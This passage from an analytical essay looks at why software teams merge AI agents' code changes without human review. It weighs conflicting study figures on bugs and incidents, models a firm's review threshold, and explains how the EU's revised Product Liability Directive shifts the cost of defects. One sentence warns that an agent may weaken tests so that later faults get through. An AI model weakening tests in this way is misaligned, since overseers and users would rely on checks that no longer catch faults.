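Agents rarely merge their own work without permission. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an agent or bot account approved only 54 (0.24%) of the merged agent changes. A person had already reviewed 33 of those, and automatic merging that people had set up could explain the rest. People, or systems they had configured, therefore merged nearly all the unread code in these projects.

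Osmani believes nobody decided to stop reviewing and the volume became too much for reviewers. The Faros data don't include reasons, so they can't confirm this. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of a more deliberate choice. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the unreviewed share of agent changes was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, it was between 8% and 14% whatever the type. The share of projects that merged every agent change unreviewed also fell steadily.

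When defect rates differ between kinds of change, skipping the changes with the lowest expected loss is consistent with the all-or-none rule. But these teams may be wrong about tests, because an agent that weakens a test can let later faults through.

The firm-level results fit with a rise in unreviewed merges because a change that nobody reviews has no review time or comments. Suppose a firm used to merge 100 changes a month, 10 of them unreviewed, and now merges 136, 18 of them unreviewed. The unreviewed share has risen from 10% to 13%, but reviewers also read 118 changes instead of 90 and may well take longer over each. Faros found more unreviewed merges, longer reviews and 25% more comments per change in its own data.

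The two sources disagree more seriously about the consequences. Faros reports 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents per change, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Faros' incident figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%. If both figures covered the same teams and the number of developers was stable, incidents per change would have risen by about 36%. Averaging each team's percentage change could explain the 242.7% figure, because a team that went from one incident to four would count as a 300% increase. Faros also lacks the comparison group that Chen and Stratton had.

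### Making firms pay for more of the loss

If a firm skips review because other people bear the loss, making it compensate them raises its own *L*. In the example where 4% of changes had a defect, the firm bore 40% of the $5,000 loss, so it reviewed only if the defect rate was above 6.25%. If the law made it bear 80%, the threshold would fall to about 3.1%, below the 4% defect rate, and the firm would review.

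Catalini and colleagues also expect vendors to start selling guaranteed results and compensate customers if an agent's work fails. A vendor that must pay when work fails has a reason to verify it, and can charge for doing so. They warn that only a few large firms may have enough capital to offer such guarantees.

The most important new law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which revises its Product Liability Directive. Inside Privacy explains that it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, whether or not they were at fault. According to Reed Smith, the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. On 5 December the rules were still four days from applying to any product, and there was no evidence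 yet of their effect on review. Baird (2026) reported in September that only three member states had put the directive into national law and twelve more had draft laws.

The directive also makes claims easier to win, which matters because someone harmed by software usually can't inspect its code. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rules on access to evidence and explains that courts can presume a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the company shows otherwise.

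Suppose an escaped defect costs the firm $2,000 directly and its customers $3,000. If customers recover a tenth of their losses on average, the firm's *L* is $2,300, and the firm reviews changes when more than 5.4% of them have a defect. If easier claims let customers recover half, *L* rises to $3,500 and the threshold drops to about 3.6%, so a firm with a 4% defect rate would start reviewing.

Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company that reviewed a change carefully still has to pay if the product is defective and causes harm. The company therefore gains nothing from a review that catches few defects, except perhaps some evidence for its defence. It gains from the cheapest way to prevent the harm, which may be a constraint when the error is common and well defined.

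The directive raises *L* only for the kinds of harm it covers, which include psychological harm and damage to property. It leaves other claims, such as those based on a contract, to national law. When a supplier's faulty software costs a business customer a day of sales, the supplier's *L* may still depend mainly on the contract between them.
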